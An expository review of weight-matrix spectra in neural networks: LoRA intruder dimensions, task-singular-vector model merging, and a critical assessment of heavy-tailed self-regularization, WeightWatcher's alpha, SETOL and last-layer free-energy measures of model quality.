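Shrinking an intruder also shrinks the total change, which might reduce forgetting by itself. Xie and Alanwar controlled for this by comparing interventions of equal size, and found that the layers above the threshold were responsible for the forgetting. Limiting strong added terms according to their thresholds reduced forgetting by 62% in the most fragile model, without reducing task performance.

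Intruder dimensions cannot explain all forgetting, because full fine-tuning produced almost none of them but generally forgot more than LoRA. LoRA forgot more at high learning rates and when RoBERTa was trained on six tasks in a row. In the six-task experiment, each task added its own intruders, and the low-rank LoRA models lost earlier tasks fastest. Counting intruders may help to choose between two LoRA models, as Shuttleworth and colleagues suggest, but it is a poor way to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning.

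### Merging models

Task Arithmetic adds together the weight changes from fine-tuning the same base model on different tasks. This can give one model that does all the tasks without further training, but the changes can interfere with each other. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a finding from *No Task Left Behind* (2025) that the overall cosine between two changes is a poor predictor of how well they merge. The cosine can be small even when the changes' top singular directions overlap strongly.

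Gargiulo, Crisostomi and colleagues (2025), in *Task Singular Vectors*, measure this overlap layer by layer. They decompose each task's change, place all the left singular vectors side by side in a matrix U and all the right ones in V, and put the singular values on the diagonal of Σ. The interference is

‖(UᵀU − I) Σ (VᵀV − I)‖₁

where ‖ ‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the entries. For two tasks with one term each, this equals (σ₁ + σ₂) times the absolute cosine between their output directions times the absolute cosine between their input directions. It is zero if either pair is perpendicular. That is somewhat generous, because two changes that respond to the same input but write in perpendicular directions can still disturb later layers.

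To merge T tasks, the method keeps the top 1/T of each task's singular terms. It then replaces U and V with the closest matrices whose columns are perpendicular, and multiplies them back together with the singular values. If two tasks have output directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the replacement splits the adjustment equally, turning each direction by 18 degrees, to (0.95, −0.32) and (0.32, 0.95). Truncation has to come first because an n-dimensional space can contain at most n perpendicular directions, and T complete sets would need nT.

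Gargiulo and colleagues tested the method on CLIP image encoders fine-tuned for up to 20 classification tasks. The table gives the accuracy of the smallest encoder after merging, as a percentage of what the separate fine-tuned models achieved:

| Merging method | 8 tasks | 14 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Arithmetic | 76.5 | 72.1 | 66.8 |
| Truncation only | 75.2 | 71.0 | 66.3 |
| Perpendicular directions only | 82.6 | 75.7 | 69.9 |
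| Both | 92.3 | 87.9 | 84.3 |

Truncation alone slightly hurts performance, but it makes the second step far more effective. The full method beat Task Arithmetic in absolute accuracy by an average of 15 points for this encoder and 11 for the largest one, where Task Arithmetic's own accuracy was higher. Without merging, compressing each task's change to 3% of its singular terms lowered average accuracy by only about 1.5%.

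A merged model applies the same weights to every input, which reduces accuracy on individual tasks. *Model Merging* (2026) therefore develops a version that selects the most relevant task singular vectors for each input.

The results for image encoders may not carry over to large language models. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) compared Task Arithmetic with two other methods that also work directly on the weights but are more elaborate. Only Task Arithmetic consistently produced merged models that were better than the best of the models that went into them. According to the study, researchers had tested subspace-based methods mainly on vision-language models and small language models.

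## Does a heavy-tailed spectrum predict a good model?

Someone who downloads a single finished model has no base model to compare it with, and often has neither its training data nor a suitable test. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney proposed that one can judge a model's quality from its weights alone, because good training gives weight matrices a heavy tail of large singular values. Their theory, heavy-tailed self-regularization (HT-SR), summarizes each matrix by one number, the tail exponent alpha, which Martin's free tool WeightWatcher computes.

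### Measuring the tail

Let λ = σ² be a squared singular value. A spectrum has a power-law tail if, above some starting point λ_min, the density of these values falls off as

p(λ) ∝ λ^(−α)

The share of tail values larger than x is then proportional to 1/x^(α−1). Doubling x halves this share when alpha is 2 and cuts it to an eighth when alpha is 4, so a smaller alpha means a heavier tail. The Hill estimator computes alpha from the n values in the tail:

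α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λᵢ/λ_min)

If the tail starts at 2 and its values are 2, 4, 8 and 16, dividing each value by 2 and taking the natural logarithm gives 0, 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. These add up to 4.16, so alpha is 1 + 4/4.16 = 1.96. Multiplying the whole matrix by a constant doesn't change the ratios, so alpha depends on the shape of the spectrum and not its size.

Alpha depends heavily on where the tail starts. Starting the same tail at 4 gives an alpha of 2.44, and starting it at 8 gives 3.89. WeightWatcher tries different starting points and chooses the one that minimizes the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the data and the fitted curve. Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, warn that too high a starting point leaves too small a tail and inflates alpha. Even with the right starting point, the standard error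 is about (α − 1)/√n, where n is the number of values in the tail. For an alpha of 3 estimated from 50 values, that is 0.28.

### From random-like to heavy-tailed

Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, model a trained matrix as noise plus signal. They sort spectra into five phases of increasing signal, plus a sixth that they consider pathological:

| Phase | Squared singular values |
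|---|---|
| Random-like | Fit the Marchenko-Pastur law |
| Bleeding-out | Begin to spread past the upper edge of the bulk |
| Bulk+spikes | A few stand clearly apart from the bulk |
| Bulk-decay | The edge of the bulk blurs into a tail |
| Heavy-tailed | No edge separates signal from noise |
| Rank-collapse | One or a few dominate, and the matrix loses most of its rank |

Small, old networks such as LeNet5 had spectra with a bulk and spikes. The spectra of nearly all the large models Martin and Mahoney examined, including AlexNet and Inception, looked heavy-tailed.

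They also moved a miniature AlexNet through the phases by changing its training settings. As they reduced the batch size from 500 to 2, the spectra of its fully connected layers went from random-like to heavy-tailed, and test accuracy rose. Extreme weight penalties produced rank collapse. Spectrum and accuracy can therefore change together, but batch size affects both, so the experiment does not show that one causes the other.

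Later work linked ranges of alpha to these phases. In Prakash and Martin's summary, an alpha above 5 or 6 indicates a nearly random layer, and values between 2 and about 6 indicate a layer that has learned, with 2 as the ideal. A layer with an alpha below 2 may be overfitting, or fitting peculiarities of the training examples. In *SETOL*, Martin and Hinrichs (2025) use statistical physics to argue that 2 is the boundary between generalization and overfitting.

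### Hundreds of public models

The main evidence comes from Martin, Peng and Mahoney's *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (2020, published in Nature Communications in 2021). They ran WeightWatcher on hundreds of public models, mostly image classifiers, and compared the results with accuracies others had published. They did not train any models or use test data.

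Their measures differ in what they capture. The Frobenius norm and the largest singular value measure size, while the average alpha over all layers measures shape. Weighted alpha combines the two by multiplying each layer's alpha by the logarithm of its largest λ and averaging the products. The table shows how much of the variation in accuracy each measure explained (R²) within a family of models:

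| Family | Models | Frobenius norm | Largest singular value | Weighted alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| ResNet, larger collection | 19 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

All three measures predict well, and the pure size measures predict best in two of the four families. Weighted alpha has only a small advantage in the wider comparison. Across the 27 combinations of architecture and dataset that Martin and colleagues list, the average R² is 0.68 for weighted alpha, 0.66 for the Frobenius norm and 0.59 for the largest singular value. Weighted alpha beats the Frobenius norm in 17 of the 27. For ResNets trained to identify birds, the Frobenius norm ranked the models in exactly the right order, while weighted alpha tended to reverse it. Martin and colleagues' summary of 108 models leaves out architectures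 where the measures did not rise with test error, so it overstates how well they predict.

Average alpha, which measures only the spectrum's shape, was worse than the other measures at ranking good models within a family, but it did distinguish a poorly trained model from a good one. OpenAI's original GPT and GPT-2 small have the same number of layers, but GPT-2 small had more and better training data. Weighted alpha (7.01 for GPT, 9.62 for GPT-2 small) and the norms wrongly favoured GPT. Unweighted alpha ranked the two correctly, because many of GPT's layers had values above 6, some as high as 12, while none of GPT-2 small's exceeded 6. Among the larger GPT-2 models, average alpha was 3.82 for medium, 3.97 for large and 3.81 for XL, so it did not follow their steady improvement with size.

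Alpha is even less reliable for comparing models from different families. It stays near 2 through most of the deepest ResNet, rises from about 2 to 5 through the convolutional layers of VGG, and reaches 8 in places in DenseNet. Martin and colleagues therefore advise caution when comparing very different architectures. In *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, a critique of the whole approach, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) measured an average alpha of 4.29 for a vision transformer with 79.1% accuracy on ImageNet and 3.38 for a ResNet34 with 73.3%. The less accurate model had the lower alpha, which is supposed to indicate a better model.

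*Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Yang and colleagues as evidence that tail-based measures are also strong predictors of quality for language models. The paper's own measure uses only the last layer's weights and compares the sum of the squared singular values with the sum of their logarithms. It correlated strongly with accuracy among public image classifiers and within the Pythia and Qwen3.5 families. This supports the idea that a spectrum carries information about quality, but it is not direct evidence for alpha, which is a different measure.

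### A late collapse after grokking

Prakash and Martin followed alpha through a single long training run. They trained a three-layer MLP on 1,000 MNIST digits, without weight decay and with starting weights eight times the usual size. The network memorized the digits early and grokked later, with test accuracy peaking after about a million steps. They continued training to ten million steps. Training accuracy stayed perfect, but test accuracy fell to about 50%, which they call anti-grokking.

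| Alpha | 100,000 steps (memorized) | 1 million steps (best test accuracy) | 10 million steps (collapsed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Second layer | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Average | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |

Alpha distinguished all three stages, but the total weight norm and three other measures did not distinguish the collapse from the successful stage. With a little weight decay, test accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of collapsing, and alpha levelled off near 2.

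The value of 0.9 needs careful interpretation because the Hill estimator always gives values above 1. A fit can give a lower value only if it also cuts off the tail at an upper limit. Such values may describe almost the whole spectrum, not just its tail.

The collapsed network also had what Prakash and Martin call correlation traps. To find them, WeightWatcher shuffles a matrix's entries at random, which destroys any pattern in their arrangement, and checks for singular values that still lie outside the Marchenko-Pastur bulk. One cause is a nonzero average entry, since adding a constant to every entry adds a rank-one term that shuffling does not remove. In the 200 × 200 second layer, an average of 7% of the entries' standard deviation is enough to reach the threshold for an outlier. Traps also appeared late in the run with weight decay, where accuracy held up, so they are not a sure sign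 of collapse.

A follow-up study, *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (Prakash and Martin, 2026), weakens the case for alpha as a warning sign. It treats correlation traps as the primary signal and alpha as secondary. It also adds a small transformer that learns modular addition. When the transformer generalized best, its spectra already followed a very heavy power law throughout. Alpha then rose above 2 as the transformer collapsed, whereas it fell in the MLP. If a departure from 2 in either direction can mean collapse, alpha is hard to interpret without knowing the model's history.

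### Changing the spectrum and keeping the model

Mason-Williams and colleagues argue that a measure of a model's quality should stay the same if the model's behaviour does. In their first example, one weight matrix in a ReLU network is multiplied by b and the next by 1/b, without changing the network's output. This rescaling can give each layer's norms and weighted alpha almost any value, but it leaves alpha the same.

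Averaging over layers helps with some metrics, although Mason-Williams and colleagues say it does not. Martin and colleagues averaged the logarithms of the norms, and the two factors of b cancel in that average. In weighted alpha, they cancel only if the layers have the same alpha. Suppose two layers have alphas of 2 and 4, and the largest λ in each is 100. With base-10 logarithms, their weighted alpha is (2 × 2 + 4 × 2)/2 = 6. For b = 10, the largest λs become 10,000 and 1, and weighted alpha drops to 4. For b = 0.1, it rises to 8.

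Rescaling ReLU neurons gives another, exact argument against alpha itself, because it can change alpha without changing the function the network computes. Suppose four neurons have perpendicular input weight vectors of length 1. All four squared singular values are 1, so there is no tail. Multiplying the neurons' input weights by √2, 2, √8 and 4, and dividing their output weights by the same numbers, changes the squared singular values to 2, 4, 8 and 16. Alpha is then 1.96, close to the supposed ideal.

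Mason-Williams and colleagues instead tested alpha by replacing whole layers. They trained 100 MLPs with five hidden layers on MNIST, to an average accuracy of 96.8%. Each layer's average alpha was between 3.8 and 4.8. They then replaced one layer at a time, either with its own initial weights or with new random weights from the same distribution.

| Layer replaced | Change in accuracy, starting weights (points) | Same prediction as the intact model (%) | Change in accuracy, fresh weights (points) |
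|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −39.9 | 57 | −86.9 |
| 2 | −6.3 | 92 | −86.7 |
| 3 | −1.9 | 96 | −86.6 |
| 4 | −1.4 | 97 | −87.4 |
| 5 | −1.7 | 96 | −87.0 |
| 6 | −7.0 | 91 | −86.8 |

Both kinds of replacement scattered alpha over a wide range, mostly above 6. Alpha did not distinguish harmless replacements from those that reduced the network to guessing, since its average rank correlation with accuracy was −0.05. Even the harmless replacements changed the network's function. Replacing layers 3 to 5 with their starting weights raised the test loss by 0.30 to 0.36, so the networks were considerably less confident in the right answers.

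In large pretrained models, the researchers replaced one matrix at a time with random weights. The table shows averages over all layers. For the language models, accuracy is the share of next tokens they predict correctly.

| Model | Matrix replaced | Accuracy, intact → replaced (%) | Alpha of the new matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | Query, key and value | 79.1 → 77.8 | 18.0 |
| Vision transformer | MLP input | 79.1 → 52.8 | 16.7 |
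| GPT-2 large | Query, key and value | 43.9 → 43.6 | 22.9 |
| GPT-2 large | MLP input | 43.9 → 41.8 | 24.4 |
| Pythia-1B | Query, key and value | 47.7 → 41.6 | 33.6 |
| Pythia-1B | MLP input | 47.7 → 32.2 | 29.3 |

Randomizing an attention matrix in GPT-2 large barely affects the model, because its other layers compensate. ResNet34 showed the opposite error, in which alpha looks normal but the model performs badly. When one of the layers that reduce the image's resolution was randomized, 43% of the new matrices had an alpha between 2 and 6, but the model's accuracy averaged only 16%.

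In another set of experiments, Mason-Williams and colleagues fixed the singular values of the MNIST network so that alpha lay between 2 and 6, between 10 and 12, or between 18 and 20, and trained only the singular vectors. Accuracy was similar in all three cases, but the 90.2% reached in the highest range was well below the 96.8% from ordinary training. The result therefore shows only that a network can be reasonably accurate without an alpha between 2 and 6.

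Networks whose singular values all started at 1 and were free to change are a better counterexample. They reached 97.5% accuracy with an average alpha of 34.5. When only the singular values could change, alpha was 10.2, closer to the recommended range, but accuracy was only 37.2%. Most of the learning in this task was in the singular vectors, which alpha doesn't measure.

### Is the tail a power law?

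The fitted exponent, alpha, is easiest to interpret if the tail follows a power law. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve, can look similar over a short range. But it has no single exponent, because its slope on a log-log plot steepens towards larger values. The fitted alpha then depends on where the tail is assumed to start.

Mason-Williams and colleagues used likelihood-ratio tests at the 5% level to compare a power law with four alternatives. These are the results for 145 weight matrices in GPT-2 large:

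| Alternative | Power law preferred | Alternative preferred | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 14 | 0 | 131 |
| Log-normal | 0 | 0 | 145 |
| Power law with an exponential cutoff | 0 | 18 | 127 |
| Stretched exponential | 0 | 3 | 142 |

The tests never favored either a power law or a log-normal over the other, because a single matrix has too few tail values to tell them apart. In the other pretrained models, the tests favored the log-normal for 10 of 37 matrices in ResNet34, 7 of 50 in the vision transformer, 3 of 49 in the smallest GPT-2 and none of 64 in Pythia-1B. They never favored the power law in these models.

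The result for the small MNIST networks became clearer when the researchers pooled each layer's values across all 100 networks, giving up to 51,200 values per layer. The log-normal then fitted significantly better in all six layers. The cases where a power law with an exponential cutoff fitted better are less of a problem for HT-SR, which allows for such cutoffs. Alpha may still usefully summarize a tail that is not a power law, but then there is less reason to give particular values, such as 2, a special meaning.

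### Matrix shape, model size and training settings

The shape of a matrix affects alpha even when the matrix contains only noise. Under the Marchenko-Pastur law, a tail that starts at the average λ has an alpha of about 2.5 in a square random matrix and about 3.8 in one with four times as many rows as columns. The elongated matrix has a narrower spectrum, so its tail looks lighter. Prakash and Martin accept that the upper limit of the good range depends on the ratio of rows to columns. Comparing alpha between layers of different shapes therefore requires a correction.

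WeightWatcher usually starts the tail further out, which gives larger alphas for random matrices. Mason-Williams and colleagues drew 10,000 random 512 × 512 matrices from the standard starting distribution. The median alpha was 9.0, but 16.6% of the matrices had an alpha between 2 and 6, as did 8.0% of 768 × 768 matrices. An alpha of 5 is therefore weak evidence that a layer has learned anything. Lower values are much better evidence, since no random matrix in any of these tests had an alpha below 3.3.

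Model size confounds the comparisons within families. VGG, ResNet and DenseNet models differ mainly in depth, and the deeper ones are usually more accurate. Any quantity that changes steadily with depth will therefore predict accuracy, whether or not it measures how well the layers have learned. Some families have only four to six models, which is too few to tell whether the quantity measures learning or just tracks depth. A fair test would compare models of the same size and architecture that differ only in how well they were trained. GPT and GPT-2 small come close, but they are a single pair.

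Training settings also affect both the spectrum and accuracy, as batch size did in Martin and Mahoney's experiment. Muon produces flatter spectra than AdamW, but not necessarily worse models. In the MNIST networks, alpha at the end of training closely followed alpha at the start, and standard starting weights led to values between 2 and 6. Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that this usual range partly reflects common initialization methods. Networks that started with an alpha between 1 and 3 failed to learn the task, so the starting spectrum was still relevant to performance.

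### How supporters of alpha can respond

Ordinary training does not produce the rescaled networks, in which one neuron's incoming weights are multiplied by 4 and its outgoing weights are divided by 4, and weight decay discourages such imbalances. A measure could therefore work well on the models people actually train, even though someone could construct exceptions. This is a good answer to the exact rescaling argument, which shows only that exceptions are possible, but a weaker one to the network with an alpha of 34.5, which reached high accuracy through gradient descent from an unusual starting point. The measure is also unreliable when the model comes from a stranger, who could rescale the weights to make them look well trained.

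A second response is that alpha correctly identified the replaced layers as untrained. A random matrix in GPT-2 large had an alpha of about 23, which indicates an untrained layer under HT-SR. The model kept its accuracy because it depended little on that layer. Replacing one of 145 matrices this way also raises the average alpha by only about 0.13, though the differences in average alpha between the GPT-2 models are about as large. This response supports using alpha to detect untrained layers, but not to judge how much a layer matters.

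Supporters can also reply that critics attack stronger claims than they have made. Martin and colleagues aimed to predict trends across related models, not to evaluate a single model. Prakash and Martin acknowledge that a layer with an alpha near 2 may generalize badly and that very well-trained models may have layers with fairly large alphas. Most of the critique's results are consistent with these limits, but the limits also rule out the most attractive use of alpha, judging a single downloaded model by whether its alphas lie between 2 and 6.

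The last-layer measure of Wilson and colleagues avoids some of the objections. At its best setting, it depends only on the ratio between the arithmetic and geometric means of the squared singular values, which does not change when the whole layer is rescaled. Replacing the last layer with random weights also reduced the vision transformer and ResNet34 to about 0.1% accuracy, so both models need that layer. But rescaling individual neurons before the last layer would still change the measure. Its derivation also assumes that the network fits its training data exactly, which large language models generally do not.

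## Why would heavy tails arise and go with good models?

An explanation of why trained weight matrices develop heavy-tailed spectra does not necessarily explain why such spectra go with accuracy on new data. For example, a large learning rate could make the tail heavier and improve the model through unrelated mechanisms.

### Gradient noise

Martin and Hinrichs report that the entries of trained weight matrices almost always fit a Laplace distribution, which has light tails. The heavy tail of the spectrum must therefore come from correlations between the entries. The simplest way to give a matrix a heavy-tailed spectrum is to draw its entries independently from a heavy-tailed distribution. Martin and Mahoney used such matrices to model trained layers, and one with power-law entries had a spectrum much like that of a layer in AlexNet.

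*Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) traces heavy tails to the random choice of training examples, which multiplies the weights by random factors as well as adding noise to them. Suppose each step doubles a weight with probability 1/3, halves it with probability 2/3, and then adds a little noise. The weight usually shrinks, but an occasional run of doublings makes it huge. Kesten showed in 1973 that such a process has a power-law tail, whose exponent is the k for which the kth power of the random factor averages 1. Here k is 1, because 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1, so the chance that the weight exceeds x falls roughly as 1/x.

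The main support for this account comes from Martin and Mahoney's miniature AlexNet, where smaller batches, which give noisier gradients, also gave heavier-tailed spectra. But Kesten's mechanism produces heavy tails in the weights, and the 2020 paper leaves heavy tails in the spectra as an open problem. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney, 2025) adds that the mechanism seems to occur mainly when training is chaotic.

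Researchers also disagree about whether gradient noise is heavy-tailed. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) found light-tailed noise in every case it tested, while *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) found heavy-tailed noise in a small language model trained on web text. The disagreement matters little for Kesten's mechanism, which produces heavy tails even when the random factors are never larger than 2.

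### Correlations learned from data

Large datasets often have a covariance matrix with a power-law spectrum, which a network could inherit. Hodgkinson and colleagues show that combining such a covariance with a lighter-tailed matrix preserves the covariance's tail exponent. But different architectures trained on the same dataset have different exponents, so the architecture or the training must contribute too.

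*Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (2022) gives evidence that the heavy part of a spectrum contains learned structure. In one experiment, the correct output depended on only five directions in the input. After training, the weight matrix had five outliers and a heavy-tailed bulk, and the space spanned by its 100 leading singular vectors aligned with the five directions. Networks with heavy-tailed spectra also generalized better than those whose spectra stayed the same or gained a single outlier. The five input directions explain the number of outliers, but they don't explain why the bulk became heavy-tailed.

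### Large early steps without noise

Kothapalli, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Crafting Heavy-Tails in Weight Matrix Spectrum without Gradient Noise*, removed both causes. They trained a network with 1,500 hidden neurons to learn a function that depends on only one direction in its 1,000-dimensional input. The inputs were independent Gaussian numbers, so there was no heavy-tailed covariance to inherit. Every step used all the training examples, so there was no gradient noise. Ten steps with a large learning rate were enough to give the first layer a heavy-tailed spectrum.

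The process starts with an outlier singular value. Plain gradient descent needed a learning rate of about 2,000 to produce one in a single step, but Adam needed only 0.1. Adam's first step keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient, up to a constant. The gradient is nearly rank one, and so is its matrix of signs, which has a singular value of about √(1500 × 1000) = 1,225. Multiplying by the learning rate of 0.1 gives about 122, well above the largest singular value of the random starting matrix, about 70. In later steps the outlier interacts with the bulk, and the two can merge into a heavy tail. Kothapalli and colleagues link this to how the singular vectors of the weights align with those of the updates, but leave the exact relationship to future work.

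The worse network sometimes had the heavier tail. The network trained on 2,000 examples had an alpha of 1.8 and overfitted, while the one trained on 8,000 had an alpha of about 1.9 and a much lower test loss. In the first network, an outlier was still far from the bulk of the spectrum, but in the second the bulk had absorbed it. Adding noise to the training labels made the network worse, but the spectrum alone did not show how much harder the task had become.

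The experiment shows that heavy tails can arise without gradient noise, but it doesn't show that large models get their tails this way. Large models take many more steps, usually much smaller ones, and learn far more than one direction. The published version, *From Spikes to Heavy Tails*, describes the set-up as much simpler than large-scale networks. In another teacher-student model, *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (2026) derives a Marchenko-Pastur bulk with outliers but no heavy tail. The time between outlier and tail can also vary widely. *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics* (2026) notes that one run may develop a heavy tail at step 5 and another at step 190, yet both may end with a similar alpha.

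### Heavy-tailed spectra without heavy-tailed entries

Hodgkinson and colleagues offer a statistical model of the spectrum instead of a model of training. It starts from the repulsion between the singular values of a random matrix. For N squared singular values λ, they take the joint probability density to be proportional to

Πᵢ w(λᵢ) × Πᵢ﹤ⱼ |λᵢ − λⱼ|^(κ/N)

The function w describes how likely each value would be on its own, and κ sets the strength of the repulsion. Strong repulsion keeps the values in a rigid arrangement with sharp edges, while under weak repulsion they behave almost like independent draws, some of which fall far from the rest.

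Structure in a matrix weakens the repulsion. The eigenvalues of a diagonal matrix are just its entries, so they do not repel each other at all. If the matrix consists of separate blocks, an eigenvalue repels only the others in its own block. The formulas that Hodgkinson and colleagues give, some of them fitted numerically, lead to these values for a symmetric 1000 × 1000 matrix made of 10 × 10 blocks:

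| Structure | κ |
|---|---|
| None | 1000 |
| Eigenvectors built from those of a 10 × 10 and a 100 × 100 matrix | 10.1 |
| 100 separate blocks | 9.0 |
| 100 separate blocks that commute with one another | 0.1 |
| Diagonal | 0 |

If κ grows without limit as the matrix grows, the spectrum follows the Marchenko-Pastur law. If κ stays finite, it follows the High-Temperature Marchenko-Pastur (HTMP) distribution, which has no upper edge. The matrix entries need not be heavy-tailed in either case.

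Let γ be the ratio of the matrix's shorter side to its longer side, and scale the matrix so that the mean of λ is 1. The variance of λ is then γ under the Marchenko-Pastur law. Under HTMP it is γ(1 + 2/κ), which follows from moments that Wilson and colleagues derive. A κ of 2 doubles the variance, and a κ of 0.1 makes it 21 times as large.

For weight matrices, the HTMP density at large λ is proportional to

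λ^(κ/2γ + κ/2 − 1) exp(−κλ/2γ)

A smaller κ slows the exponential decay but doesn't remove it, so this tail is not strictly a power law. The power in front of the exponential is also not the usual alpha, since it would correspond to an alpha below 1. If HTMP is right, a fitted alpha between 2 and 6 describes the power and the exponential together over a limited range.

HTMP fitted the miniature AlexNet's spectra well as the batch size changed, with κ falling from 5.5 to 1.9 and then 0.001 in the three heaviest-tailed cases. HTMP needs a separate covariance matrix to produce outliers. Hodgkinson and colleagues fitted κ to each spectrum rather than predicting it from the architecture and training, so the good fit does not show that weak repulsion causes the heavy tails. They also consider it premature to link κ to generalization.

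### SETOL and the special role of alpha = 2

Martin and Hinrichs address the second question with SETOL, their semi-empirical theory of learning. It extends a classic model in which a teacher vector t defines the correct output t·x for each input x, and a student vector s tries to match it. If both vectors have length one and the inputs are independent with variance one, the expected squared error is 2(1 − s·t), which depends only on the overlap s·t between student and teacher.

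SETOL replaces the vectors with matrices. The trained layer is the teacher, and the theory averages over random students that resemble it. A layer has high quality if these students tend to agree with it. For a large layer, the average depends only on the spectrum, through a function called the R-transform, which encodes the spectrum's mean, variance and higher cumulants. The quality of the whole model is the product of its layers' qualities. Calculating a layer's quality requires choosing a formula for the R-transform. In the special case of ideal learning, Martin and Hinrichs recover weighted alpha.

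They assume that only the leading part of the spectrum generalizes, and they define it by a condition on the squared singular values it contains:

Σ ln λᵢ = 0

The retained values multiply to 1, so this part of the matrix preserves volume. For example, if the values are 8, 2, 0.5, 0.125 and 0.05, the first four multiply to 1 and the fifth is left out. Martin and Hinrichs call this the ERG condition, after the exact renormalization group, a method in physics that removes minor details from a system and adjusts the description of the rest.

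Unlike alpha, the condition depends on the scale of the matrix. Doubling every weight changes the values to 32, 8, 2, 0.5 and 0.2, and multiplying the largest of these together never gives 1, however many are included. Martin and Hinrichs acknowledge that one must choose a suitable normalization first.

Martin and Hinrichs report that 80 to 90% of layers in large, well-trained networks have an alpha between 2 and 6, and that the best public models rarely have layers below 2. The mean of a power-law distribution also becomes infinite when alpha falls to 2. In a pure power-law tail, the top 1% of values make up 5% of the total when alpha is 4, 10% when it is 3, and 46% when it is 2.2. Below 2, a few directions dominate the layer, however large it is. This makes overfitting plausible but does not prove it, since those directions could be useful.

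In the main tests, which used a three-layer MLP, an alpha near 2 and the ERG condition tended to occur together. The same was true in large pretrained models. When the researchers overloaded one layer of the MLP with learning, its alpha could fall below 2, the network performed worse, and its behaviour depended on its training history. Alpha and the ERG condition both come from the same spectrum, so they could agree even if neither measures generalization. The overloading experiment is more direct evidence about generalization, but only in a small network.

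### The free energy of the last layer

Wilson and colleagues start from a different measure of quality, the marginal likelihood. This is the probability of the correct training outputs if the network keeps its learned features but draws its last-layer weights at random. Good features make this probability higher. The free energy is its negative logarithm, so a lower free energy is better.

Computing it normally requires the training data. But suppose the last layer reproduces the training targets exactly, using the smallest weights that can do so. The features can then be written in terms of the targets and the last-layer weights. The terms that involve only the targets are the same for every model trained on that dataset, so they cancel in a comparison. What remains is

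F = (c/2) × mean(λ) − ½ × mean(ln λ) + ½ ln(2π/c)

where c is the strength of the regularization. The first term penalizes large weights, and the second penalizes small singular values. The best c is 1/mean(λ), which gives

F = 1.42 + ½ ln(arithmetic mean of λ / geometric mean of λ)

If a layer's two squared singular values are 4 and 1, their arithmetic mean is 2.5 and their geometric mean is 2, so F is 1.42 + ½ ln 1.25 = 1.53. F is 1.80 for values of 16 and 1, and reaches its minimum of 1.42 when the two values are equal. The measure therefore favours an even spectrum, which seems to contradict the idea that heavy tails are good.

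To connect it to heavy tails, Wilson and colleagues calculate F for a spectrum that follows HTMP. They define heaviness as κ/β, where β is the rate of the exponential decay, and prove that for a fixed κ there is one best heaviness, 2γ/c. But κ/β equals 2γ times the mean of λ, apart from any gap below the smallest value, so for a given matrix shape it measures the size of the weights rather than the shape of the tail. When κ/β is held at its best value, F falls as κ rises, and the spectrum moves towards the Marchenko-Pastur law.

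Wilson and colleagues reply that a random matrix would not fit the training data, so trained networks cannot reach this minimum. Among networks that fit, the best by this measure is the one whose spectrum is closest to Marchenko-Pastur. On this account, heavy tails are an unwanted result of fitting the data, and lighter ones are better. This agrees with the view that very heavy tails mean overfitting, but not with the claim that a layer improves as its alpha falls from 6 to 2.

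### How well it predicts

Wilson and colleagues compared the free energy with older measures on public ImageNet classifiers. The table shows each measure's rank correlation with accuracy, which should be strongly negative for a useful measure.

| Classifiers | Free energy | Frobenius norm | Weighted alpha | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current, without dropout or vision transformers | −0.71 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
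| Current, with dropout before the last layer | 0.00 | −0.42 | −0.45 | −0.08 |
| Older ResNet, VGG and DenseNet weights | 0.48 | −0.88 | −0.87 | 0.54 |

Dropout switches off random activations during training. The first row leaves out the two kinds of classifier on which the free energy did poorly, so −0.71 makes it look better than it would with them included. The figures for the Frobenius norm and weighted alpha change sign between the first and last rows, which suggests that they partly reflected how people trained networks at the time.

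For language models, the correlation was −0.66 across six Pythia models on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and −0.77 across six Qwen3.5 models on a test of knowledge and reasoning. This is weak evidence, because random orderings of six models would give correlations at least this strong, in either direction, about 18% and 10% of the time, respectively. The models also differ in size, which affects both the spectrum and the score.

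The free energy also followed test error closely during training. For two ResNet50 image classifiers, the correlations were 0.93 and 0.98 when the researchers set c from the weights at the point of lowest test error, but poor when they set it from the current weights. Using the weights at the lowest-error point also makes the best heaviness coincide with the lowest test error almost automatically, because c is then 1/mean(λ) at that point. The correlations for Pythia-1B and Pythia-12B, 0.99 and 0.97, are more convincing because they did not depend on this choice.

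### Do language models meet the assumptions?

The derivation requires the last layer to reproduce its training targets exactly. Language models cannot do this, because the same context can have different continuations in the training text. The vocabulary is also too large for an exact fit. Pythia has about 50,000 tokens but at most 5,120 dimensions in its last layer, so its table of outputs has rank 5,120 or less. The table of correct next tokens has one independent column for each distinct token that occurs, so its rank is far higher. Wilson and colleagues derive a second version of the formula for models with more outputs than dimensions, but it still assumes that the targets have low rank. Both versions also use squared error, which is not the loss language models minimize.

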